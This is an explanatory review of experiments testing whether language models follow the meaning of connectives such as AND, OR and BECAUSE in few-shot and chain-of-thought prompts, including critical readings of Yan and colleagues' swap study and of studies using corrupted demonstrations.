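# Do language models follow the meaning of logical connectives in prompts, or only their position and form?

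## Connectives, solved examples in prompts, and what it means to track a connective

A connective is a word that relates two statements, such as AND, OR, IF, BECAUSE or THEREFORE. NOT attaches to a single statement, but logicians treat it alongside the others. Changing only the connective can change what follows from a sentence. For example, a listener can conclude that the door is open from "the alarm is on and the door is open", but not from "the alarm is on or the door is open".

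Large language models, programs that learn from text to predict how a text continues, often answer logical questions containing connectives correctly. They may do so by using the meaning of a word like AND, or they may have copied the form of a worked solution and filled in the blanks. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by changing the connectives in a prompt (the text a model receives) and recording the effect on the answers. How to interpret that effect depends on the logic of the exchanged words and where in the prompt they were exchanged.

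### Few-shot prompts and chains of thought

Many of the experiments use a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved examples before the question it must answer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, with such prompts. They usually gave it 10 to 100 examples, each with its completion, and then one last example to complete. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed, so GPT-3 could learn from the examples only while processing the prompt.

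Each solved example is a demonstration, and the new question at the end is the query. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes the demonstrations and query together as ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁), where a single mapping g turns every x into its y, and the right answer to the query is g(xₙ₊₁). This notation assumes that the demonstrations and the query follow the same rule. That assumption will cause problems below, because if an experimenter changes a word in the demonstrations, a careful reader may suspect that the rule has changed for the query too.

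Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a chain of thought to each demonstration, which is a series of intermediate reasoning steps written out before the answer. The model then writes its own steps before it answers the query. With eight such demonstrations, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best result at the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Connectives matter a good deal in this format because they mark how one statement in the chain leads to the next.

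Here is a complete prompt of this kind, with two demonstrations and a query:

```
Rule: If the tank is full AND the valve is open, the pump runs.
Facts: The tank is full. The valve is open.
Question: Does it follow that the pump runs?
Reasoning: The tank is full AND the valve is open. THEREFORE the pump runs.
Answer: Yes

Rule: If the oven is hot AND the timer is set, the bell rings.
Facts: The oven is cold. The timer is not set.
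Question: Does it follow that the bell rings?
Reasoning: Neither condition holds. THEREFORE the rule does not apply.
Answer: No

Rule: If the alarm is on AND the door is open, the light is red.
Facts: The alarm is on. The door is closed.
Question: Does it follow that the light is red?
Reasoning:
```

The model continues from the last line. The right answer is "No". (The light might still be red for some other reason; the rule just gives no ground for concluding that it is.)

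### AND and OR agree half the time

AND and OR have exact definitions in logic, which makes them operators as well as connectives. They are also truth-functional. As the Open Logic Project's *Chapter 10 Truth-functional connectives* explains the term, the truth or falsity of the parts settles the truth or falsity of the whole, with nothing left over. A table can therefore give the entire meaning of each:

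| First statement | Second statement | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

The two columns differ only in the middle rows. The alarm query belongs to one of those rows because the alarm is on and the door is closed. With AND, the condition fails and the answer is "No". With OR, one true part is enough, so the condition holds, the light is red and the answer is "Yes". If the door were also open, the answer would be "Yes" with either word, and if the alarm were off and the door closed, it would be "No" with either.

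A swap, which exchanges one connective for another and leaves everything else alone, thus often leaves the right answer where it was. It may do so far more than half the time, since test questions need not spread evenly over the four rows. Premises in a demonstration are usually true, which puts them in the top row. In the pump demonstration above, OR could replace AND throughout and the conclusion would still follow. A model with a perfect grasp of OR would have no reason to react. (If the experimenter swaps the word only in the reasoning line and leaves the rule alone, the line stays true but no longer suffices for the conclusion, a subtler kind of damage.)

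The discussion so far uses OR in the inclusive sense, "at least one". English also has an exclusive sense, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives the example of a parent who offers a child the toy robot or the toy truck, meaning only one of them. Exclusive OR is false in the top row, where both parts are true, so it differs from AND in three of the four rows. Unless an experimenter specifies which sense is meant, the right answers are not settled.

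### Why BECAUSE has no truth table

Two true clauses joined by "because" can make either a true or a false sentence. Schnieder (2011), in *A Logic for 'Because'*, shows this with "JFK died because he was shot", which is true, and "JFK died because Chernobyl exploded", which is false although JFK did die and Chernobyl did explode.

The truth table for "because" fails in only one row. "P because Q" implies both P and Q, so, like "P and Q", it is false whenever either part is false. In the top row, where both are true, its truth depends on whether Q helps to explain P. The explanation may be causal, as with the shooting, but it need not be. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but his death did not cause her widowhood in the way a bullet causes a wound. A larger table with a row for every possible circumstance would not help. "It is true that P" and "P" hold in exactly the same circumstances,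 yet, as Schnieder notes, most philosophers in the debate about truth accept "it is true that P because P" and reject the reverse.

Connectives also differ in whether order matters. Swapping the two sides of AND doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, but swapping the clauses of a true BECAUSE-sentence normally makes it false. There is some dispute over whether this holds without exception.

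"Because" can also introduce evidence, a use that bears directly on chains of thought. In "She must like Ann a lot, because she typed Ann's script for her", the typing is evidence for the liking, but if either explains the other, the liking explains the typing. Schnieder leaves this evidential use out of his logic. But a line of reasoning that opens with BECAUSE, lists its premises and ends in a conclusion seems to use the word this way. If AND replaces that BECAUSE, every statement in the line can remain true, but the line no longer claims that the premises support the conclusion. A score that counts only final answers does not reflect this change.

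A model's behaviour can still show the link. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) test for it with invented names, so that models can't answer from knowledge of the world. If a speaker prefers X to Y *because* she hates snowy winters, then X has no snowy winters. If *however* replaces *because*, the conclusion about X reverses, even though her preference and her dislike stay the same. Brubaker and colleagues distinguish this ability from placing connectives correctly in fluent prose, which a model might do without drawing the right conclusions from them.

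A model "tracks" a connective here if its conclusions change when the connective's meaning requires them to and otherwise stay the same. "Understand" means the same thing. Both words describe behaviour that an experimenter can test and imply nothing about inner experience.

### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

According to the position hypothesis, the model registers only that something fills the connective's place, and copies the format. The idea comes from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024). In *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?*, they swapped AND, OR and BECAUSE in demonstrations, or replaced them with APPLE or BANANA, and found little change in accuracy. They concluded that the models mainly recognise the need for a "syntactic linkage" between neighbouring statements.

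The association hypothesis is that the model uses the meaning a connective usually had in training, even when the prompt gives it a different one. Under the meaning hypothesis, the model uses the meaning the connective has in the prompt and draws the conclusions that follow from it.

Suppose an experimenter edits the alarm rule in the query, keeping the alarm on and the door closed:

| Edit | Position hypothesis | Association hypothesis | Meaning hypothesis |
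|---|---|---|---|
| OR replaces AND | still "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| APPLE replaces AND | still "No" | unstable, since APPLE has no usual logical meaning | "No" if the prompt makes clear that APPLE stands for AND; otherwise the rule has no settled sense |
| AND stays, but the prompt defines it as "at least one of the two" | still "No" | still "No" | "Yes" |

The swap tests the position hypothesis against the association and meaning hypotheses. It cannot separate association from meaning, because OR keeps its ordinary sense and both predict the same answer. Separating them requires redefining a word, and even then, a model that still answers "No" could be following either position or association. Replacing a connective with a non-sequitur word (an irrelevant word such as APPLE) is the most striking edit but probably the least informative, because nobody can say what the right answer is until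 the prompt gives APPLE a meaning.

*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of behaviour that fits the association hypothesis. In circuit notation, AB normally means "A and B", A+B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The prompt redefined AB as A+B and asked for the simplest form of AB + A′B. Under the usual meaning, the answer is B. Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ is true. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, while Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition. This is one item from a set of 30, so it illustrates the error but is weak evidence of how common it is.

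A word's old meaning can also influence a model without deciding its answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" and compared the probabilities of two continuations, "forest", which fits the glossary, and "hospital", which fits ordinary usage. A control prompt replaced "doctor" with a word that has weak associations. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by about 16.6 in the control prompts but by only 8.0 with "doctor". A lead of 8.0 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". The average effect was in the same direction in all 11 models, none of them larger than about 9 billion parameters. The study tested ordinary nouns and adjectives, not connectives, but its results suggest that association comes in degrees, and that a model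 may follow a new definition while its usual associations still favor the old meaning.

### Relabelling

Suppose the rule in the oven demonstration above used OR instead of AND, but the answer was still "No" when the oven was hot and the timer was not set. One such example would look like a mistake, but after several, a reader would reasonably infer that OR in this prompt means what AND usually means. For the alarm rule with OR, that reader would answer "No", which is correct given how the prompt uses OR. An experimenter who scored answers by the usual meaning of OR would record that the reader had failed to notice the swap.

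This is relabelling, in which the prompt uses a word consistently in a new sense that the reader can infer from the examples. APPLE can come to mean AND in the same way. Relabelling competes with the position hypothesis as an explanation for models' apparent indifference to connectives, because it assumes that the model adapts to new meanings rather than ignoring meaning. Yan and colleagues found that when they exchanged AND and OR in the demonstrations, the models' outputs exchanged them too. This fits relabelling well, but a model that merely copies the format would do the same.

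In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can relabel at all, using classification labels. For instance, they marked every positive film review "negative" and the reverse. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that fully adopted the new usage would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had largely adopted the flipped labels. Smaller models' scores barely changed. Larger models also did well when "foo" and "bar" replaced the labels, which is close to what APPLE does to a connective. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to adopt flipped labels. PaLM's score went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never scored meaningfully below guessing.

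Those models are now old, and later studies of small models conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks and found that they never answered correctly under the flipped meanings. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks of contextual understanding. The two studies use different tasks and scoring methods, so it is too early to name a size at which relabelling begins. Relabelling seems possible in large models, and an experiment on connectives has to rule it out.

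Relabelling works only if the same word replaces a given connective throughout the prompt. If the experimenter draws a new random word for each slot, the model has no new meaning to infer, and steady accuracy needs some other explanation. The demonstrations must also include a middle row of the truth table, where AND and OR differ. The two demonstrations in the sample prompt come from the top and bottom rows, so no reader could learn from them which connective an unfamiliar word stood for.

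### Three places to change a connective

An experimenter can change a connective in the demonstrations, in the query, or in the reasoning the model is writing. Changing the demonstrations leaves the query intact, so its right answer normally stays the same and the experimenter checks whether accuracy drops. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the connectives, relabelled them, or relied on the query alone, which in the alarm example contains everything the model needs.

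Changing the query is a more direct test. Replacing AND with OR in the alarm rule makes "Yes" the right answer, so a model that still answers "No" has missed the change, provided that nothing earlier in the prompt redefined OR.

To manipulate the model's own reasoning, the experimenter has to intervene while the model writes. In *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026), a program checks the latest stretch of output at every step for a phrase from a list of connectives, which covers ten kinds of relation from conjunction to cause, and intervenes where it finds one. Suppose the model has written "the rule needs the alarm on AND the door open", and the experimenter changes that AND to OR. The question still has AND, so the right answer is still "No". A model that relies on the altered line will conclude "Yes", while one that goes back to the question will correct the line and conclude "No". Both have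 responded to what a connective means, but an experimenter who scores only final answers will credit only the second.

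## Swapping AND, OR and BECAUSE in the demonstrations

In early 2024, Yan and colleagues concluded that language models "do not truly understand logical rules". They had swapped the connectives in the demonstrations, left the query unchanged, and counted correct answers. Their scores support a narrower conclusion. The smaller models also gave fewer correct answers after the swap, which the paper's discussion of connectives doesn't mention.

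### A prompt with its connectives in brackets

Yan and colleagues used three tasks from a collection of worked solutions that Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) built with the help of GPT-4 and described in *LogiCoT*. In Entailment Bank, a model gets a grade-school science question with a list of facts and must work out which conclusion follows. In FOLIO, it translates English sentences into logical notation. The third is multiple-choice reading comprehension, with passages from reasoning exams. Yan and colleagues report scores for altered connectives only on Entailment Bank and FOLIO, and they specify their edits only for Entailment Bank.

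An Entailment Bank solution puts each connective in square brackets. One item asks why the constellation Leo appears in different parts of the sky over the year. Its reasoning, slightly shortened, goes like this:

```
[BECAUSE] Leo is a constellation [AND] constellations contain stars
[INFER] Leo contains stars

[BECAUSE] Leo contains stars [AND] Earth's orbit makes stars change place in the sky
[INFER] Earth's orbit makes Leo change place in the sky
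```

AND, never OR, links the premises here and in the rest of the dataset. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, trained annotators to lay out each answer as a tree in which known facts combine step by step, with "&" standing for "and". *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) defines a step in such a tree as an inference "from a conjunction of premises to a conclusion". After two or three demonstrations, a reader can predict the word between the premises, so it adds almost no information. A person who read "Leo is a constellation [APPLE] constellations contain stars" would probably take [APPLE] to mean "and".

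Yan and colleagues divided each demonstration into the "text" (the facts and the question), the "reasoning chain" (the statements inside the worked solution) and the "pattern" (the fixed markers, mainly the bracketed words). They replaced one part at a time. Replacements for the text and the reasoning chain came from another item in the dataset or from Wikipedia. In the pattern, they swapped AND with OR and OR with BECAUSE, and also tried unrelated words such as APPLE and BANANA. They ran these prompts, with four and with eight demonstrations, on seven chat models: Meta's LLaMA2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (7, 14, 72 and 200 billion).

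### How much of the benefit survives

Most of these models get most Entailment Bank questions right with no demonstrations at all. Four intact demonstrations add between 4.5 and 11.9 percentage points. To see what the connectives contribute, one can calculate how much of that gain survives when someone alters them:

share surviving = (altered − none) / (intact − none)

For Qwen-14B, this share is (73.5 − 72.1) / (78.7 − 72.1), or 1.4 points out of 6.6, about 21%. A share of 100% means the altered demonstrations help as much as the intact ones, 0% means they are no better than no demonstrations, and a negative share means they lower the score. The scores below are for Entailment Bank with four demonstrations, and the last column gives the share with eight.

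| Model | No demonstrations | Intact | Altered connectives | Share surviving | Share surviving, eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.2% | 56.4% | 53.8% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen-7B | 53.5% | 62.7% | 59.3% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 72.2% | 76.7% | 71.9% | −7% | 22% |
| Qwen-14B | 72.1% | 78.7% | 73.5% | 21% | 73% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 74.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen-72B | 76.4% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 103% | 90% |
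| Qwen-200B | 80.9% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 105% | 106% |

With four demonstrations, altering the connectives caused essentially no drop in the three largest models' performance. LLaMA2-13B lost all of the benefit of the demonstrations, and Qwen-14B lost about four fifths of it.

The shares for these two models are unreliable, though. LLaMA2-13B gains only 4.5 points from intact demonstrations, so a one-point change in its score with altered demonstrations moves its share by 22 percentage points. Qwen-14B keeps 21% of the benefit with four demonstrations and 73% with eight, and it seems unlikely that doubling the demonstrations made it so much less sensitive to connectives.

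The effect is more consistent in direction than in size. Across both datasets and both numbers of demonstrations, altering the connectives lowered the four smaller models' scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average drop of 3.4 points across all 16. For the three largest models, the score fell in five of 12 comparisons and rose in seven, with an average change near zero. LLaMA2-13B had its largest drop on FOLIO, from 72.4% to 63.7% with four demonstrations, which is below the 68.2% it scored with none.

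Yan and colleagues' table suggests that four of their seven models lose meaningful accuracy from connective swaps or from APPLE and BANANA. Yet in discussing connectives, they write about "the model" in general and report no meaningful loss, although they remark that smaller models perform worse with nonstandard demonstrations.

It is hard to know how far to trust differences of a few points, because the paper gives neither error bars nor the number of questions. The original Entailment Bank test set has 340 questions, but a single pass over them could not have produced LLaMA2-13B's 72.2%, since 245 right answers make 72.1% and 246 make 72.4%. A score near 75% would have a standard error of about 2.3 points with 340 questions and about 1.4 points with 1,000.

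The table may also contain a copying error. On reading comprehension with eight demonstrations, LLaMA2-70B falls from 67.8% to 46.7% and 48.2% under the two replacements of the reasoning chain. The same two numbers appear in the same columns for LLaMA2-7B on Entailment Bank. This doesn't affect the connective scores, but it is a reason not to rely on any single cell.

A bigger problem is that one column, headed "Random", covers every kind of altered connective. Readers can't tell whether it reflects swaps, non-sequitur words or a mixture, and the difference matters for explaining why the smaller models did worse. If OR had hurt them more than APPLE, that would suggest that the meaning of OR had disrupted their reasoning. If both had hurt them equally, the likelier explanation would be that any unexpected word in the slot had the same effect. The edit may also have left some connectives unchanged,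 because the paper describes filling each slot with either a random word or "a word from BECAUSE, AND, OR, INFER". If words were drawn evenly from those four, a quarter of the slots filled from that list would have kept the right word.

### Why steady accuracy settles so little

This reasoning has some merit. If a model learned how to argue from the demonstrations, then demonstrations with illogical arguments should teach it poorly. That did not happen in the large models, so whatever they gained from the demonstrations probably did not include the meaning of AND.

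But a model could have learned what AND means during training, and then answered the unedited query correctly no matter how garbled the examples before it were. Steady accuracy in this experiment is consistent with the position, association and meaning hypotheses, so it can't distinguish between them.

The swap also does less damage than it seems to. The premises in Entailment Bank are established facts, so the line about Leo stays true when OR replaces AND, although the conclusion no longer follows from that line. It still follows from the list at the top of the demonstration, where both facts appear separately. The edited demonstration therefore contains a badly worded step but no false statement or wrong answer. Exchanging OR with BECAUSE, or putting APPLE in a connective's place, makes a line ungrammatical but doesn't make the answer wrong.

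The layout of the data may also have limited how much the swaps affected the answers. In the Leo item as Liu and colleagues print it, the answer comes first, followed by a compact version of the reasoning in symbols ("sent1 & sent17 -> int1") and then the bracketed version. If Yan and colleagues kept that order, a model imitating it would give its answer before writing any bracketed connective. The "&" would also still show how the premises combine, even if every AND had become APPLE.

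Another condition in the results table provides a check on what Yan and colleagues infer about connectives. They replaced the statements in the reasoning chain with unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. With four demonstrations, LLaMA2-70B still kept 71% of the benefit, Qwen-200B 76% and Qwen-72B 91%. By the same reasoning, these models don't grasp what sentences mean and only register that there is a sentence in each place. Yet Qwen-200B answered 90% of the questions correctly in that condition, which it could hardly have done without understanding them. The inference is therefore unsound. Editing a demonstration shows what a model needs *from the demonstration*. For a large model that seems to be mostly the layout of an answer, and Yan and colleagues note that the examples helped to standardise the output.

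The smaller models relied on the content of the demonstrations as well as their layout, but altering the connectives lowered their scores the least. LLaMA2-13B scored 76.7% with intact demonstrations and 71.9% with altered connectives. Its score fell to 65.2% when the reasoning chain contained obviously irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia, and to 44.5% when it contained plausible statements from other Entailment Bank items, far below its score with no demonstrations.

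Total accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Qwen-72B's accuracy went from 85.9% to 86.2% when the connectives changed. Almost every answer may have stayed the same, or one in ten may have gone from right to wrong while slightly more went the other way, which would mean the connectives mattered a good deal. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the model goes from right to wrong or the reverse, would distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

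They also did not test the position hypothesis, the claim they ended up making, which predicts that accuracy should fall when the bracketed marker is missing. Their introduction mentions deleting parts of the demonstrations, but every prompt they scored had something in the bracketed slot, except those with no demonstrations. The large models might have done just as well without any markers, in which case even the position hypothesis would overstate what the models attended to.

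### Copied swaps

Yan and colleagues mention only in passing that the models copied the swapped connectives into their own reasoning, and they don't report how often. They also note that the resulting arguments are invalid, since a conclusion that follows from "A and B" need not follow from "A or B". This is the paper's best evidence for their view, because the models' answers were no worse even though their written reasoning was invalid on the ordinary meaning of the connectives.

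It also shows that the models were sensitive to which word filled the slot. A model with a strong tendency to write AND between premises might have reverted to AND in its own reasoning, but these models apparently did not.

Relabelling could also explain the copied words. The Leo demonstration gives a reader some reason to take OR as "and", because its conclusion needs both premises, and the arguments are valid if OR means "and" throughout the prompt.

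The film-review experiments of Jerry Wei and colleagues give some guidance on whether these models relabelled, though they tested labels and not connectives. Instruction tuning made models less likely to adopt flipped labels but better at learning arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". All seven of Yan and colleagues' models are chat versions, which have had this sort of training, so they seem more likely to learn APPLE as a new word for AND than to learn OR as one, because OR's old meaning gets in the way. Yan and colleagues also used only four or eight demonstrations in all, while Jerry Wei and colleagues used 16 examples per label. Krishna Kumar never saw a model of 12 billion parameters or fewer adopt flipped meanings, which counts against relabelling in the 7B models.

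Relabelling is therefore plausible for the large models but unlikely for the small ones. It also requires that Yan and colleagues used the same substitute throughout each prompt; if they drew a new word for every slot, relabelling is ruled out. Their description of the swaps suggests a consistent substitute, but their outline of the edit reads more like a new draw for each slot.

### Telling the models that AND means OR

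In their other test, Yan and colleagues examined meaning more directly. After the demonstrations, they added a notice that the concepts of AND and OR had been swapped, gave Wikipedia's definition of each word under the other's name, and asked the model to answer the query using the revised definitions. They reasoned that a model that understood the change would swap the words in its output, writing OR where the demonstrations had AND. The smaller models did so in under 1% of outputs and the larger ones in under 5%.

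Adding an explicit instruction to swap the two words helped somewhat, though the paper gives no figure. When the prompt also included a worked example, with an original line containing AND and a "modification" containing OR, the large models swapped them in roughly 40 to 50% of outputs.

These rates count the words a model writes, which are poor evidence of how it understands them. Because every step in Entailment Bank is a conjunction, a model can find the right answer from the listed facts without using either definition, write AND by default, and still count as a failure. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) acknowledge the same problem in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, where one of their experiments told the model how to interpret a word but scored it on whether it produced that word.

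The prompt was also inconsistent, because all the demonstrations used AND in its ordinary sense and the notice then announced a different one. One reply from Qwen-200B, printed in the paper, includes an apology for a misunderstanding and an objection that the examples "don't adhere to the new definitions". It then reasons with OR, explaining that both conditions must now be true. This is the correct reading of the new definition, but the paper oddly uses the reply to illustrate confusion and doesn't state whether it was scored as a success.

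The prompt isn't strictly contradictory. The notice came after the demonstrations and contained the word "now", so an attentive reader could infer that the examples follow the old usage and the query follows the new one. But there is good evidence that examples can override an instruction that a model would otherwise follow.

Goworek and Dubossarsky told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the new word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. When they inserted one ordinary sentence about a mouse between the instruction and the query, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had little effect when there was no redefinition.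 A demonstration that uses AND in its usual sense similarly conflicts with a prompt that redefines OR to mean AND. The parallel isn't exact, because their sentence came after the redefinition, while Yan and colleagues' demonstrations came before it, where one would expect them to have less influence.

Yan and colleagues' prompts contained a lot of this counterevidence. The trees in the original dataset average 3.2 steps, so four demonstrations would contain about 13 bracketed ANDs. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured the effect of such repetition on 13 newer models. They told a model to answer every question with, say, "USA", then showed it a conversation in which it had apparently been answering "EU". After three such turns, only six of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time. Averaged over conversations of up to 50 turns, compliance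 with fixed answers of this kind ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with no significant relation to scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions. Qwen3 235B's low compliance is not evidence that it doesn't know what "USA" means.

Camassa and Shiller also found that models held to an instruction better when the answers were long and varied than when they were a single repeated expression. A bracketed AND recurring in the same slot is similarly repetitive. In their conversations, however, the instruction came before the contrary examples, which again weakens the comparison with Yan and colleagues' test.

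The condition with a worked example is the hardest to interpret as a test of logic. The prompt showed a line with AND, then the same line with OR, and asked the models to do likewise. A find-and-replace command could do this perfectly, so the models' successes are not evidence that they understood either word. Their failures are more informative. If large models got half of these simple edits wrong, something other than ignorance of logic lowered their success rate, and it presumably also did so when they had only the definitions. The supplementary instruction may not have helped, since it asked the models to swap the words and maintain logical consistency, which is impossible on the ordinary meanings of AND and OR.

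A tendency to copy the wording of the demonstrations would explain most of these results. When the demonstrations had OR between the premises, the models wrote OR. When the demonstrations had AND and a notice redefined it, the models nearly always still wrote AND. When an example showed AND changing to OR, they often made the change. This fits the authors' suspicion that these models rely heavily on surface form when they write out their reasoning. The results don't show whether the models could apply a new definition without examples that conflict with it, which Thota and colleagues, among others, have since tested on newer models.

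### What is left of the conclusion

The finding about the largest models holds up. Correct connectives in the demonstrations contributed almost nothing to their final answers on these tasks, so someone writing prompts for them could have been careless about AND and OR with little loss of accuracy. The smaller models very likely did lose a few points of accuracy, but a single column of scores can't show why. Neither result shows that models do not understand logical rules. Supporting that claim would have required questions whose right answer depended on the connective, and the experiments never changed a connective in a question.

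The results are also old, since LLaMA2 and the Qwen models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024. None was a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In Camassa and Shiller's fixed-answer tests, turning on reasoning raised the compliance of one model, the 70-billion-parameter Hermes-4, from 2% to 68%, although it sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the repeated one. A current model might well exchange AND and OR on request far more often than 5% of the time. That would show better control over its wording, but would still be little evidence of how it understands the two words.

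## Demonstrations with wrong reasoning, abstract symbols or irrelevant text

Before Yan and colleagues changed a word or two in each line of a demonstration, other researchers had made much larger changes. They replaced numbers with Greek letters, broke the arithmetic or wrote arguments that didn't support any conclusion, and the models often answered nearly as well as before. If a model loses little accuracy when a whole argument in its demonstrations is nonsense, swapping AND for another word may have little effect for reasons that aren't specific to AND.

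### Greek letters, false sums and Yoda's grammar

Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, changed one component of the demonstrations at a time and left the query unchanged. Each prompt had five to eight demonstrations, and the main results come from PaLM-62B, a smaller version of Google's PaLM. The tasks included GSM8K math problems, date calculations, and judging whether a sentence about an athlete, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line", is plausible. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly.

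| Demonstrations | Mathematics | Sports | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning steps | 10.11% | 71.08% | 31.61% |
| Intact reasoning | 27.37% | 93.67% | 45.18% |
| Abstract symbols (Greek letters, or the words ACTIVITY and DATE) | 25.70% | 92.11% | 37.41% |
| Unusual symbols (fractions, invented athletes, dates after the year 3000) | 28.20% | 79.72% | 44.50% |
| False statements | 24.39% | 46.02% | 44.84% |
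| Reasoning in Yoda's word order | 23.22% | 68.26% | 30.75% |

Replacing nearly all the numbers in the demonstrations with Greek letters lowered PaLM-62B's mathematics score by only 1.7 points. The model usually used ordinary digits for the query, and only 12.91% of its outputs contained Greek letters. Demonstrations with false equations such as 5 + 4 = 7 lowered the score by 3 points.

The sports task gave different results. The placeholder ACTIVITY did almost no harm, but invented names lowered the score by 14 points. (That prompt also changed the activities, so one demonstration describes juggling paper cups as part of basketball.) Madaan and colleagues argue that such examples hide the task, which is to check whether the athlete and the activity belong to the same sport. Assigning real athletes to the wrong sports lowered the score further, to 46.02%. That is far below what PaLM-62B achieved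 with no reasoning steps, and about what random guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. PaLM-62B seems to have picked up some of the false content as well as the sentence frame, since a model that took only the frame from the demonstrations could have filled in the right sports from memory.

Madaan and colleagues rewrote the reasoning steps in Yoda's word order ("A basketball player, Jamal Murray is"), which kept every statement true but removed the benefit of the steps in the sports and date tasks. They suggest that in the sports task, this order led the model to name the sport at the start of the sentence, before it had any reasoning to draw on. Rewriting the mathematical reasoning in the passive voice, which is ordinary grammar, also lowered the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, by 12.6 points to 53.0%.

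PaLM-62B scored 21.46% when the equations were removed from the mathematical reasoning and 10.01% when only the equations were kept, which was no better than with answers alone. So the words around the equation contributed more than the equation did. (The paper's text describes the 21.46% prompt the other way round, but the example it prints has no equation.)

These results don't fit a simple rule that form matters and content doesn't. Madaan and colleagues propose that demonstrations mainly remind the model what the task is, and that altering them hurts performance when it obscures the task. This would explain why false statements about sports hurt performance and false sums did not, since a math problem is still recognizable when its arithmetic is wrong. It would also explain why demonstrations with wrongly sorted digits slightly raised accuracy on a sorting task, from 60.6% to 64.8%. But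 the account is a little too flexible, because one can decide after seeing the score whether an edit obscured the task. A better test would have people guess the task from each set of demonstrations before any model is tested with them.

### Invalid arguments that reach the right answer

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote invalid reasoning by hand for every demonstration. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many they have left after eating 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35. The invalid one finds that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer of 39. The arithmetic is right, but the steps have no bearing on the question. Seven of the eight mathematical demonstrations still end in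 the right answer.

Other prompts kept the logic but shuffled the parts of the solution, or replaced them with material irrelevant to the question, such as a calculation about Patricia's hair in answer to the question about Leah's chocolates. The scores below are for GSM8K. The two "davinci" models are OpenAI's, and Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM whose instruction tuning included worked arithmetic solutions.

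| Reasoning in the demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Valid | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
| Out of order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |

Wang and colleagues write that invalid reasoning preserves over 80 to 90% of the performance. They are comparing the scores with invalid and valid reasoning, which were 39.5% and 48.5% for text-davinci-002. The model scored 15.4% without any reasoning steps, so invalid reasoning kept 73% of the benefit of adding them, calculated as for Yan and colleagues' models above. That is still a large share.

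The net loss of 9 points combines changes in both directions. On 196 of the 800 questions, a flip rate of about 25%, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, and in 62 of those cases it was the invalid one. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as evidence that valid demonstrations have no strong connection to good answers. It may be, but any rewording would probably have caused some of those flips, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how many.

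text-davinci-002 did not copy the bad logic. When its final answer was right, its own reasoning was almost always valid, and hard to distinguish from what it wrote after valid demonstrations. It did copy irrelevance and disorder. Of 20 solutions that Wang and colleagues checked after irrelevant demonstrations, 15 were themselves irrelevant to the question. After demonstrations with shuffled wording, 14 of 20 were incoherent. The irrelevant prompt has a confound, though. Its replacement numbers also lead to wrong final answers (21 chocolates instead of 39), so it damages more than relevance. With irrelevant wording but the original numbers and answers, the model scored 32.8%.

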